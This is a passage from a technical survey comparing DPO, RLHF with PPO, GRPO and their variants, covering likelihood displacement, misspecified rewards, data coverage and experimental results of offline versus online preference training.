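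The argument explains why the average falls but not which responses gain probability. In the refusal experiment, the starting models wrote both responses in every pair, so some fall in the preferred responses' probability was likely there too, and that fall still made the models less safe. Developers therefore can't tell whether displacement is harmful from the preferred responses' probability alone, and also have to check what the model now writes.

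### Repairs and what they cost

A common fix adds a supervised term to the DPO loss, equal to a weight times −log π(y_w|x). In the first table, the preferred response's log-probability is 4 lower in the last row than in the first, so with a weight of 0.1 the last row's total loss is 0.4 higher. In the refusal experiment, this term stopped the refusal rate from falling, but filtering the data raised the rate more. The term also keeps pushing the policy to imitate the preferred response after the pair is in the right order, even if that response was only the better of two poor ones.

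Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed a more selective version, DPO-Positive, in *Smaug* (2024). It subtracts a penalty from the gap only when the preferred response has become less likely than it was under the reference policy. With a penalty weight of 5, the loss in the last row rises from 0.513 to 1.04, while the losses in the other two rows stay the same.

Both repairs can also discourage useful changes. In the example with ten answers, DPO-Positive would penalise the policy for making any of the five weaker answers less likely if that answer appeared in the data as a winner, even though the change is an improvement. Neither repair directly controls which unseen responses gain probability.

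Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, reduce the pressure on the rejected response instead. They multiply its implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1, so the loss becomes

−log σ( β · (log ratio of preferred) − f · β · (log ratio of rejected) ).

With f at 0.5, the loss is 0.554 in the first row of the table and 0.644 in the last. Lowering the probability of the rejected response now reduces the loss less, and more of the improvement has to come from raising the probability of the preferred one.

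The drawback of DPO-Shift is a smaller gap between the two responses. Yang and colleagues compare one DPO-Shift update with one DPO update. They prove that the differences in the preferred response's log-probability and in a measure of how well the policy separates the pair are both proportional to 1 − f. For a Llama 3-8B model on UltraFeedback, they estimated that DPO-Shift made the preferred response more likely than DPO did in 71.4% of pairs, but separated the responses less well in 81.7%. They therefore recommend values of f close to 1. They also report that DPO-Shift beat DPO on a chat benchmark and in a win-rate test. For pairs whose responses are very different, f below 1 can instead make the preferred response less likely.

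Some of the problem comes from the data. Yang and colleagues found an UltraFeedback pair in which both responses are "Female." In another pair, the responses are two sentences about Dan getting a coke that differ by little more than the words "the protagonist". The first pair provides no training signal for DPO, because the gap between identical responses is always zero. The second trains the model to separate two answers that are almost equally good.

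Filtering out such pairs can mean discarding most of a dataset. Razin and colleagues could keep up to 15% of their refusal data before refusal rates fell again. They haven't shown that the filter improves general instruction-following. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) adds that a pair of similar responses may still contain useful information, even if the pair is unsuitable for a loss that widens the gap between them.

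Developers can also replace weak preferred responses with better ones. Kim and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to generate several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then made the one a reward model scored highest the new preferred response. DPO on the improved data beat DPO on the original data in 52.7% of comparisons. A second round, using samples from the newly trained model, raised the win rate to 58.6%. These results show some benefit from better responses, but not that they kept preferred responses from becoming less likely. The method also brings back a separate reward model and sampling during training, both of which DPO was meant to remove.

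### Whether PPO can have the same fault

PPO can in principle cause displacement too. When it lowers the probability of a response with a negative advantage, it can also lower the probability of a good response with similar features, because both probabilities depend on the same network.

PPO can correct this, though. If an update raised "Yes" to 76%, about three-quarters of the next samples for that prompt would be "Yes". If the reward model scored them low, PPO would reverse the change. This correction fails if the reward model overrates the answers that became more likely. Offline DPO never samples the new answer, so its loss doesn't penalise "Yes" directly.

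The closest experimental evidence concerns GRPO, which samples new responses as PPO does but has no value network. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren et al., 2025) measured the effect of one update, using eight sampled answers to each mathematics question. For some questions, the correct answers became less likely or barely more likely. Many of the wrong answers to these questions were nearly right. One listed the odd primes below 30 but left out 29, and GRPO penalised all its tokens equally, including those in the correct steps.

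Ignoring all negative advantages made correct answers gain much more probability on many questions. But it lowered the average test score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 41.1% to 39.8%, so penalising wrong answers is useful overall. Reducing the penalty only on tokens that closely resembled parts of correct answers raised the score to 41.9%.

Displacement can also come before a collapse in training. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search engine. In one run, the likelihood of correct responses declined slowly from about step 60 while the reward was still rising. After step 120 it dropped sharply, gradients grew rapidly and the reward began to fall. By the end of this phase, many wrong responses began with a correct search, so penalising them also made good searches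 less likely. All four models collapsed within 300 steps, but adding a penalty on falling likelihoods kept them stable, which is good evidence that displacement helped cause the collapse.

The same paper describes PPO as comparatively stable on such tasks. PPO's value network may help, because it can give a correct search a positive advantage even if the final answer is wrong. But a stable reward curve doesn't show that correct responses did not become less likely, so PPO could still have a milder form of the problem.

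## When DPO and RLHF stop being equivalent

Premise 4 is that DPO reaches the policy that RLHF is meant to reach. The derivation behind it assumes that the probability of every response to every prompt can be adjusted freely. In a language model, the same parameters determine all of these probabilities, so they can't be adjusted independently. The premise also requires preference data that cover the responses a trained policy might give. If either assumption fails, DPO and RLHF can end up with different policies, even if both learn from the same comparisons and each reaches its optimum.

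### A policy that cannot express the true reward

A tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for each prompt and response, can express any reward function as an implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt, but a network with far fewer parameters than there are possible responses can't express them all. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyzes what DPO does when the policy cannot express the true reward.

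Suppose a share p of people prefer one response to another, and the implicit rewards predict a share q. The average DPO loss on that pair is −p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q). This equals a constant that depends only on p, plus the KL divergence D(p ‖ q) between the true and predicted choices. Over a whole dataset, DPO therefore minimises

the sum over all pairs of n · D(p ‖ q),

where n is the number of times people compared the pair. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy can express, and frequently compared pairs pull hardest on the result. If the true reward is in that set, every D can be zero and the counts make no difference. Otherwise, the counts help decide which policy DPO produces.

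Their example has one prompt and three responses, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable parameter, t, and assigns the responses probabilities proportional to e^t, e^−t and 1, respectively. The reference policy has t = 0, so it chooses each response with probability 1/3, for an expected reward of 2.00.

The implicit rewards are βt, −βt and 0, plus a shared constant, so the third response always falls midway between the other two. In the true ranking, the second response is best, the first is in the middle and the third is worst. If t is negative, the second response correctly ranks highest, but the first ranks below the third. If t is positive, the first correctly ranks above the third, but the second ranks last.

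DPO resolves this conflict according to how often people compared each pair. Setting the slope of the loss to zero shows that DPO raises t if the number of first-third comparisons exceeds twice the number of first-second comparisons plus 1.65 times the number of second-third comparisons. If people compared the other two pairs equally often, DPO raises t, which lowers the expected reward, once first-third comparisons make up more than about 65% of the data. The expected reward falls to about 1.88 at t = 0.5, whereas it would rise to about 2.20 at t = −0.5.

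RLHF avoids this mistake if its reward model has learned the true rewards. Policy training then lowers t regardless of the counts, because lowering t raises the expected reward.

The example assumes unlimited data, labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and a perfect optimiser. Noise, overfitting and a bad learning rate therefore can't explain the result, and premise 4 is false as a general claim. How much this matters in practice is less clear. A policy with one parameter is far more restricted than a language model, and the comparison assumes RLHF already has an accurate reward model. The general theory also relies on a linear approximation that is accurate only when β is large enough to keep the policy near the reference policy, although in this example the direction of the error is the same at every β.

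### Correcting the error with AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset δ to the implicit reward of each response in the data. The loss for a pair becomes

−log σ( gap in implicit rewards + δ_w − δ_l ).

If the offsets could take any values, they could fit all the labels and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore aims to allow only offsets that would not change the RLHF solution near the reference policy. This requires δ(y) times the gradient of log π_ref(y) to average to zero over the reference policy's responses.

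In the example, this condition means that the first two responses must have the same offset. A small change in t moves probability from one of them to the other, so an equal bonus for both has no effect on which t is best. The true rewards then split into two parts:

(2, 3, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1).

The last part is an allowed offset, and the policy can express the remainder by setting βt to −0.5. AuxDPO can therefore fit all three comparisons exactly, whatever the counts. A simulation by Gopalan and colleagues gave these results, with the rewards shifted here to match the example:

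| Comparisons of 1-2, 2-3 and 1-3 | Method | t | Probabilities of responses 1, 2 and 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.40 | 47%, 21%, 32% | 1.90 |
| 5, 5, 50 | IPO or DPO-Positive | 0.10 | 37%, 30%, 33% | 1.97 |
| 5, 5, 50 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 19%, 51%, 30% | 2.20 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 2.17 |
| 10, 10, 10 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 19%, 51%, 30% | 2.20 |

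DPO's values of t correspond to β = 1. At that β, the exact RLHF optimum for this policy is close to t = −1, with an expected reward of 2.42, so AuxDPO moves in the right direction but only about half as far. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees a match only for large β.

Gopalan and colleagues also trained a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on either general preference data (UltraFeedback) or part of MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options. They then measured how many MMLU-Pro questions it answered correctly. The model scored 25.4% before this training.

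| Method | After training on UltraFeedback | After training on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO also did significantly better than DPO when training updated only the last block of the network or a small adapter. This fits the theory, since a policy with fewer adjustable parameters can express fewer rewards.

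These gains are large, but they're weak evidence that AuxDPO brings a language model closer to the RLHF solution. The experiments included no RLHF run for comparison, and multiple-choice accuracy is a poor measure of open-ended answers. The condition on the offsets is also hard to apply at this scale. An 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the responses' gradients are probably linearly independent. In that case, only offsets of zero satisfy the condition exactly. The large-model version instead uses a penalty calculated on each batch, plus a small term that keeps the offsets away from zero. Some of its benefit may therefore come from another effect, such as the offsets absorbing noisy labels.

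### When the reward model is the weaker part

RLHF loses its advantage if the reward model is limited instead of the policy. Suppose the policy in the example can represent any distribution, but the reward model can express only rewards of the form (a, −a, 0). With counts of 5, 5 and 50, the reward model learns (0.4, −0.4, 0). At a β of 1, RLHF then produces the same poor policy that DPO found before, which earns 1.90. DPO's policy is unrestricted, so it learns the true preferences and earns 2.58.

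*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) covers all four combinations. It assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and compares policies by true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

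In the last case, DPO and RLHF perform equally well if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards, because both methods then learn the same wrong reward.

A weak reward model is a realistic problem because reward models can be much smaller than the policy, as InstructGPT's was. But Shi and colleagues argue that when the two networks are the same size, the policy's task is harder. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy has to choose each token according to the value of everything that might follow it. That value depends on both the reward and the reference policy's token probabilities, so it can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

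DPO could also need more data because of this difference. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward on the first token depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, a reward model fitted to use this sparsity can reduce its error to roughly k · log(d)/n, while DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, these errors are about 345/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants.

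However, the faster rate requires a search for the best set of k features, which is infeasible for large d. For an estimator that is practical to compute, the proven error bound shrinks only with the square root of n. At the sample sizes where the lower bound for DPO applies, this guarantee is no better than DPO's. Ordinary reward model training may therefore not achieve the advantage that is possible in theory.

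Shi and colleagues found the predicted pattern in experiments with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2-large. They restricted the policy by freezing half its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF performed better with the restricted policy and an accurate reward model, while DPO performed better with the full policy and the weak reward model. These runs used *online DPO*, which samples new responses during training and gets labels for them, so they don't test offline DPO directly. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a reward model recovered the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

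DPO's win over PPO in the original DPO paper's film-review experiment has been attributed to a weak reward model, but DPO won even when PPO used the true reward.

Shi and colleagues also prove that when the policy is too limited, online DPO can produce a worse policy than RLHF, even if it samples new responses using a scheme designed to make it follow the RLHF objective. Sampling new responses helps more when the data leave out important responses.

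### Which responses the data have to cover

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) measures coverage by dividing a response's probability under a trained policy by its probability under the reference policy, which supplies the responses that people compare. *Global coverage* means that no possible policy makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. *Local coverage* applies this limit only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

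Global coverage is a very strong condition. If a policy may concentrate on any response, every response needs a reference probability of at least 1/C. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of 50%, the whole response has a probability of 2^−100, so C would have to be at least 10^30.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail completely without global coverage, even if its implicit rewards are accurate on the reference policy's responses. For example, there might be three possible responses, of which the reference policy gives only the first two. If the implicit rewards of those two are both too low by 0.05 and β is 0.1, each has only e^−0.5, or 61%, of its optimal probability. The remaining 39% of the total probability goes to the third response, which nobody has judged. Since the reference policy never gives that response, the KL divergence of the DPO policy from the reference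 policy is infinite.

RLHF calculates its KL penalty on responses sampled from the policy, so it would penalise this shift. If the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy cannot exceed 2R/β. The reference policy has no penalty, and no other policy can score more than 2R above it, so a policy with a larger divergence would lose more to the penalty than it could gain in reward.

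The trained policy then falls short of the optimum by at most a constant multiple of C · √ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses. DPO's bound uses the global constant for C, while RLHF's uses the local one, which is never larger and can be much smaller.

This result depends mostly on the limit on the reward model's scores. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF could fail in the same way if those scores were unlimited. They justify treating the two methods differently on the grounds that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, while DPO has no equivalent limit on its log ratios. The infinite divergence also requires a response with zero reference probability, as in Xu and colleagues' example, but a softmax gives every response a nonzero probability. Local coverage is also a demanding requirement. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the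 KL limit is 20 nats, which allows a policy to always give a response that the reference policy gives about once in 500 million times.

Song and colleagues also prove that global coverage is enough for DPO, assuming that DPO has learned an accurate implicit reward. This is compatible with Gopalan and colleagues' example, where the policy can't express such a reward. In that example, the reference policy gives each response a third of the time, so C is only 3, but DPO still makes the policy worse.

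### Adding fresh samples without labels

Motivated by coverage theory, Song and colleagues add the missing part of the KL penalty to DPO. Their method, *hybrid preference optimisation* (HyPO), trains on the ordinary DPO loss plus a KL penalty calculated on new responses from the current policy. Nobody has to label these responses, so HyPO needs no reward model or value network, but it again requires sampling from the policy during training.

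On Reddit summaries judged by GPT-4, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had a win rate of 50.5% when trained with HyPO, compared with 44.4% with DPO, and its KL divergence was 49 nats instead of 69. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 46.4% with HyPO and 42.2% with DPO, and the divergence was 27 nats instead of 45. When Song and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat, DPO lowered its MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09.

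The summary results, averaged over three seeds, support the idea that DPO's own constraint is too weak. But the two methods end at different KL divergences from the reference model, and DPO often performs worse as that divergence grows. Using a larger β or stopping earlier might have produced part of the gain.

A network can also make up for missing data by generalising. Song and colleagues describe three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a policy that scores each response by a weighted sum of its features. Suppose people compare only the first two responses and prefer the second. DPO shifts weight from the first feature to the second, which raises the probability of the third response most. Once the second response is e times as likely as the first, the probabilities have moved from a third each to 9%, 24% and 67%.

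If the true reward depends on the features in the same way, the third response is the best one, and DPO has made it more likely without any data about it. The policy has then improved even though the preferred response became less likely. If the third response is bad, the same update is harmful, as when DPO trained models towards "No" and they began to answer "Yes". Shared parameters can therefore extend coverage or spread errors, depending on whether responses that the network represents similarly are also similar in quality.

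### A penalty on extreme ratios

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, think that the KL penalty itself is too weak for both DPO and RLHF. Their alternative, *chi-squared preference optimisation* (χPO), needs no new samples. If z is the ratio between a response's probabilities under the policy and the reference policy, DPO uses log z as the basis of the implicit reward. χPO uses z + log z instead:

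loss = −log σ( clip( β · (z_w + log z_w) − β · (z_l + log z_l) ) ).

The clip keeps the gap between −2R and 2R, where true rewards range from 0 to R. This loss comes from repeating the DPO derivation with a chi-squared penalty added to the KL penalty. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so making a rare response 10,000 times as likely incurs a very large penalty.

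The earlier two-response example, where B starts at 1% and scores 1 point above A, shows the difference. The table gives B's probability at the optimum.

| β | KL penalty | KL and chi-squared penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | 93% |

At a β of 0.1, the chi-squared penalty prevents most of the damage if the score for B is a mistake, but also most of the gain if B really is better. Developers can recover that gain with a smaller β, and they have more room to choose one because the response probabilities change more gradually as β changes. With rewards between 0 and R, the largest possible ratio of a response's trained probability to its reference probability is about 1 + R/β under χPO's penalty but can reach e^(R/β) under the KL penalty alone.

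The chi-squared divergence also measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to another policy. A policy's *coverage coefficient* is the average of z over its own responses. If a policy always gives the same response, the coefficient is 100 when the reference probability of that response is 1%, and a million when it is one in a million. If a learned reward has a mean squared error of ε on the reference policy's responses, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most the square root of the product of ε and the coefficient. Penalising the coefficient therefore keeps the policy to responses on which the learned reward is still informative.

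Huang and colleagues use this to prove a guarantee that DPO lacks. For any comparison policy, χPO will find a policy that earns nearly as much true reward, given enough data and a suitable β. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to the comparison policy's coverage coefficient. For DPO, it depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, even if that policy is of no interest. Adding a supervised term to DPO, a common repair for likelihood displacement, doesn't provide the same guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, which is unrealistic for language models.

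The right β for this guarantee depends on the coverage of the chosen policy, which developers don't know in advance. If they set β without knowing it, the data requirement grows with the square of the coverage coefficient. The data requirement also grows exponentially with the reward range R, and raising R from 1 to 2 multiplies it by at least 55. Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, but a test on one task can't establish that the theorem's assumptions hold for language models in general.

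One of those assumptions is that the policy can express the optimum, so χPO addresses poor coverage but not a limited policy. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the extra z term doubles every comparison's initial pull on t, so their relative strengths stay the same. With counts of 5, 5 and 50, χPO would also start by raising t and making the best response less likely.

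## Results of PPO, offline and online preference training compared

In theory, either RLHF or DPO can produce the better policy, depending on the data and on what each network can express. Experiments that compare PPO with offline DPO are hard to interpret because the methods differ in the source of the reward, the loss, and whether responses are sampled during training.

Some methods lie between these extremes. In *iterative DPO*, the policy generates new responses to a set of prompts, and a judge (usually a reward model) picks the best and worst response to each prompt. DPO trains on these pairs, and the cycle repeats with the updated policy. *Online DPO* collects new responses for every update.

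| Method | Source of the labels or rewards | Responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO or GRPO | Reward model or automatic check | Fresh | Policy gradient |
| Online DPO | Reward model or automatic check | Fresh at every update | DPO |
| Iterative DPO | Usually a reward model | Renewed each round | DPO |
| Offline DPO with a judge | Reward model or automatic check | Fixed | DPO |
| Ordinary offline DPO | Labels in the dataset | Fixed | DPO |

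An experiment isolates one difference only if the methods match in the other two columns. PPO and ordinary offline DPO differ in all three.

### PPO against DPO on dialogue, safety and code

Xu and colleagues compared DPO with the version of PPO they had stabilised with larger batches and two other changes. They trained Llama 2 7B with both methods on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of dialogue comparisons. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answers 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30% of the time, and judged the rest ties.

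DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718 on a separate reward model not used in training. Basic PPO had scored almost as high without the three changes, so careful tuning of PPO doesn't explain DPO's lower score. Iterative DPO closed more than 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO using the same loss as DPO.

The next test used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. Xu and colleagues preferred the more helpful response in a pair if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The helpfulness scores are relative to a model that the dataset's creators released, and higher is better.

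| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |

Much of DPO's safety problem therefore came from its starting model and data. Fine-tuning on safe responses brought the starting model closer to the preference data, and filtering removed pairs that carried little information about safety. But the last filter also removed every pair that Xu and colleagues had labelled by helpfulness, which probably explains the drop in the helpfulness score. PPO, which needed none of these changes, was as safe as iterative DPO and much more helpful.

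The largest gap was on CodeContest's programming problems. For each problem, Xu and colleagues sampled 1,000 programs, ran them on public tests and submitted ten to hidden tests. The starting model, based on CodeLlama-34B, solved 15.2% of the problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while DPO lowered it to 0.0%. After one pass over the data, the DPO model wrote many meaningless code snippets. Likelihood displacement could cause this collapse, but the researchers didn't report the likelihoods needed to confirm it.

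PPO had more information in this comparison because it received test results for the programs it wrote during training, while DPO learned only from correct and incorrect programs already in the dataset. However, iterative DPO also had test results for its own programs and still solved only 3.2% of the problems. On APPS, the other programming dataset, it did worse than the starting model at all three model sizes.

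The failure of iterative DPO is still weak evidence against the DPO loss. On APPS, Xu and colleagues sampled only five programs per problem and, if none was correct, used a solution from the dataset as the winner. The policy might almost never write such a solution, so part of the training data was not on-policy. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. After PPO, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 29.4% of introductory APPS problems, down from 30.0% before PPO.

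### A smaller gap when both methods have the same labels

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with PPO by training the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with each method on each of five preference datasets. PPO's reward model learned from the same comparisons as DPO. Eleven benchmarks covered six kinds of skill. PPO's average score across those skills was higher than DPO's on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points on average.

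| Skill | Average difference, PPO minus DPO | Range across the five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 | +0.5 to +6.6 |
| Safety | +2.3 | −0.7 to +12.1 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 | −1.0 to +5.4 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 | −1.1 to +1.6 |
| Factuality | −0.1 | −0.4 to +0.7 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 | −8.0 to +2.2 |

Coding is the only skill on which PPO did better than DPO with every dataset. The safety result depends almost entirely on one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where DPO made the model much less safe and PPO reduced its safety by less. Without that dataset, PPO's average safety score would be 0.2 points lower than DPO's.

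The choice of data affected scores far more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 preference datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. A developer with a poor dataset would therefore gain more from replacing it than from switching to PPO. Xu and colleagues' programming results look unusual compared with these, although the two studies' benchmarks differ too much to compare the gaps directly.

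### Keeping the loss fixed and changing the samples

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same loss, IPO, for both offline and online training. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large model supplied the gold labels. It had 11 billion parameters, and the policy had 770 million. Offline IPO trained directly on the labelled pairs. Online IPO trained on fresh pairs from the current policy, labelled by a smaller preference model that had been trained on the same data.

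The offline and online versions both over-optimised on all four datasets, but the online version generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on every dataset. Its advantage was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training but only one for online training, so the tuning favoured the offline version.

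The online version used an explicit preference model as well as fresh samples, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of sampling. Tang and colleagues tested five possible explanations for the gap.

Online training may do better because its data covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the labelled pairs from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the policy makes the same updates from the same starting point. When the pairs were randomly shuffled, most of the advantage disappeared, so the order must matter as well as the coverage. An online policy trains on responses that it currently tends to give, while a shuffled dataset may start with responses from a much later policy. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled data worked nearly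 as well as online training. Tang and colleagues also report that small amounts of shuffling did no harm, so the responses don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

**Response quality.** Poor responses in the original data do not seem to explain why offline training did worse than online training. Tang and colleagues generated new pairs with the final online policy, whose responses were much better, and labelled them with the gold model. Offline training on these pairs produced a policy only slightly better than the starting model and far worse than the online policy. This contradicts the usual theory, in which the optimal policy is better than the one that generated the data. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails because it assumes that the data cover every possible response.

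The preference model was better than the offline policy at picking the better of two responses. But among offline policies, the more accurate ones did not write better responses. Online policies wrote better responses than offline ones, even though they often did worse than chance at ranking the pairs in the original dataset. Likelihood displacement may be one reason, since the probability of the dataset's preferred responses fell in all the runs and fell most in the offline ones.

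Tang and colleagues replaced IPO, a contrastive loss, with supervised training on the better response in each pair. Online training still did better on most datasets, but shuffled online data now worked about as well as fresh samples. Coverage may therefore explain the gap for the supervised loss, while the order of the data also matters for a loss that lowers the probability of rejected responses.

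**Model size.** Policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters reached higher peaks than the original policy. The gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank only slowly as policies got larger, and Tang and colleagues couldn't tell whether it would eventually close. They didn't test models near the size of today's largest.

Offline training worked better if at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. This fits the result of the shuffling experiment, since those responses are on-policy for the first updates. Making the two responses in a pair differ more in quality did not help by itself.

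### How fresh the samples need to be

Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often the model that generates responses received the latest weights. In *semi-online DPO*, it receives them once every s updates. Online DPO has s = 1, while in offline DPO all the responses come from the starting model. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, checking answers automatically, and separately on chat prompts, using a reward model to score responses.

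Every method in these experiments, including offline DPO, had access to the same judge. The difference between offline and online DPO therefore isolates the effect of fresh samples much better than Tang and colleagues' main comparison does. The difference between online DPO and GRPO comes mostly from the loss function.

| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
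| Starting model | 47.4% | 21.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 38.3% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 59.4% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 60.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 55.0% | 54.3 |

The last two columns measure chat quality as judged by GPT-4o, with AlpacaEval scores corrected for length. Fresh samples made a large difference on all three tests, but neither loss was consistently better. Online DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval and GRPO on Arena-Hard, while their difference on mathematics was smaller than the standard error.

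On mathematics, refreshing the generator only every 100 updates (s = 100) still gave 58.9%, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that a little shuffling is harmless. Chat training at s = 100 was too unstable, but the chat dataset had only 1,000 prompts, so 100 updates were about three passes over it.

These results make it unlikely that the DPO loss alone caused the failures on Xu and colleagues' programming problems. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped any mathematics problem whose sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect, so both responses in every pair came from the model itself. The preferred responses did not become much less likely during training, and adding a supervised term to the loss brought no benefit. However, all of this evidence comes from one starting model, and mathematics differs from programming in many ways.

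Using a reward model to label fresh samples also lets the policy exploit it again. In the chat runs, responses grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model scored longer responses higher. Lanchantin and colleagues limited the effect by choosing the checkpoint with the best reward after correcting for length. Online DPO on chat alone also lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics together avoided this drop and reached 57.3%.

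### Separating the reward model from fresh samples

Iterative DPO does better than ordinary offline DPO only partly because it uses fresh samples. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, also tested the effect of an explicit reward model. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue comparisons labelled by a larger gold model. The explicit reward model had the same base network as the policy and was trained on the same comparisons.

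The results cover four combinations. The figures are average win rates, as judged by the gold model, against the starting model's responses and the dataset's preferred responses.

| | Fixed responses | New responses in each of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward only | 63.3% (offline DPO) | 66.8% |
| Explicit reward model | 68.0% (distillation) | 72.7% (iterative DPO) |

The reward model added about 5 or 6 points and new responses added about 4 or 5, so both seem to matter. The comparison isn't perfect, because distillation uses the reward model's predicted probabilities, while iterative DPO uses the model only to pick a winner and a loser. When Zhang and colleagues also used the probabilities in iterative training, the win rate rose to 74.3%.

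*Preference distillation* starts by training a reward model on the comparisons. It then replaces the certain label in the DPO loss with a target probability:

target = α + (1 − α) · p,

where p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that people would prefer the labelled winner. Here α lies between 0 and 1, and α = 1 gives ordinary DPO. Suppose p is 0.7. With α at 0, the policy aims for an implicit reward gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With α at 0.5, the target probability is 0.85 and the gap is 1.73. Both targets are finite, unlike ordinary DPO's when every label looks certain.

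The policy never samples a response during this training, so it cannot find the reward model's errors by sampling, but it can still learn errors that appear in the target probabilities. Zhang and colleagues describe the method's results as comparable to iterative DPO's, but in this experiment it closed only half of the gap. Training took 1.55 hours, compared with 0.92 for offline DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO.

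The ranking changed when the labels were noisy. With 30% of the labels reversed, distillation had an average win rate of 59.6%, compared with 54.4% for iterative DPO and 49.1% for offline DPO. With 45% reversed, distillation fell to 39.9% and offline DPO to 37.6%, but iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, getting worse with each round. Fresh samples therefore help only if the judge is good enough, because a poor judge can mislabel the new responses in every round and move the policy further in the wrong direction.

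### Why a reward model can help without new data

A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on. This follows from the *data processing inequality*, the information-theory theorem that processing data cannot add information about their source. Sampling from the policy adds no information about those preferences either. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why training a reward model and sampling from the policy should then produce better models than training directly on the same comparisons.

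They first prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy under ideal conditions, where the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards and training finds each optimum exactly. This holds for any amount of data and any coverage, provided that the policy can also express the optimum. It agrees with Shi and colleagues' result that the two methods perform equally well when their networks have the same limits.

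Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging a response can be easier to learn than producing one. In Sudoku, for example, checking a finished grid requires only a simple rule about rows, columns and boxes, whereas filling in an empty one requires a search. A learner might infer the rule from a modest number of labelled grids, then practice to find a strategy that satisfies it. Inferring the strategy directly from the same grids is harder.

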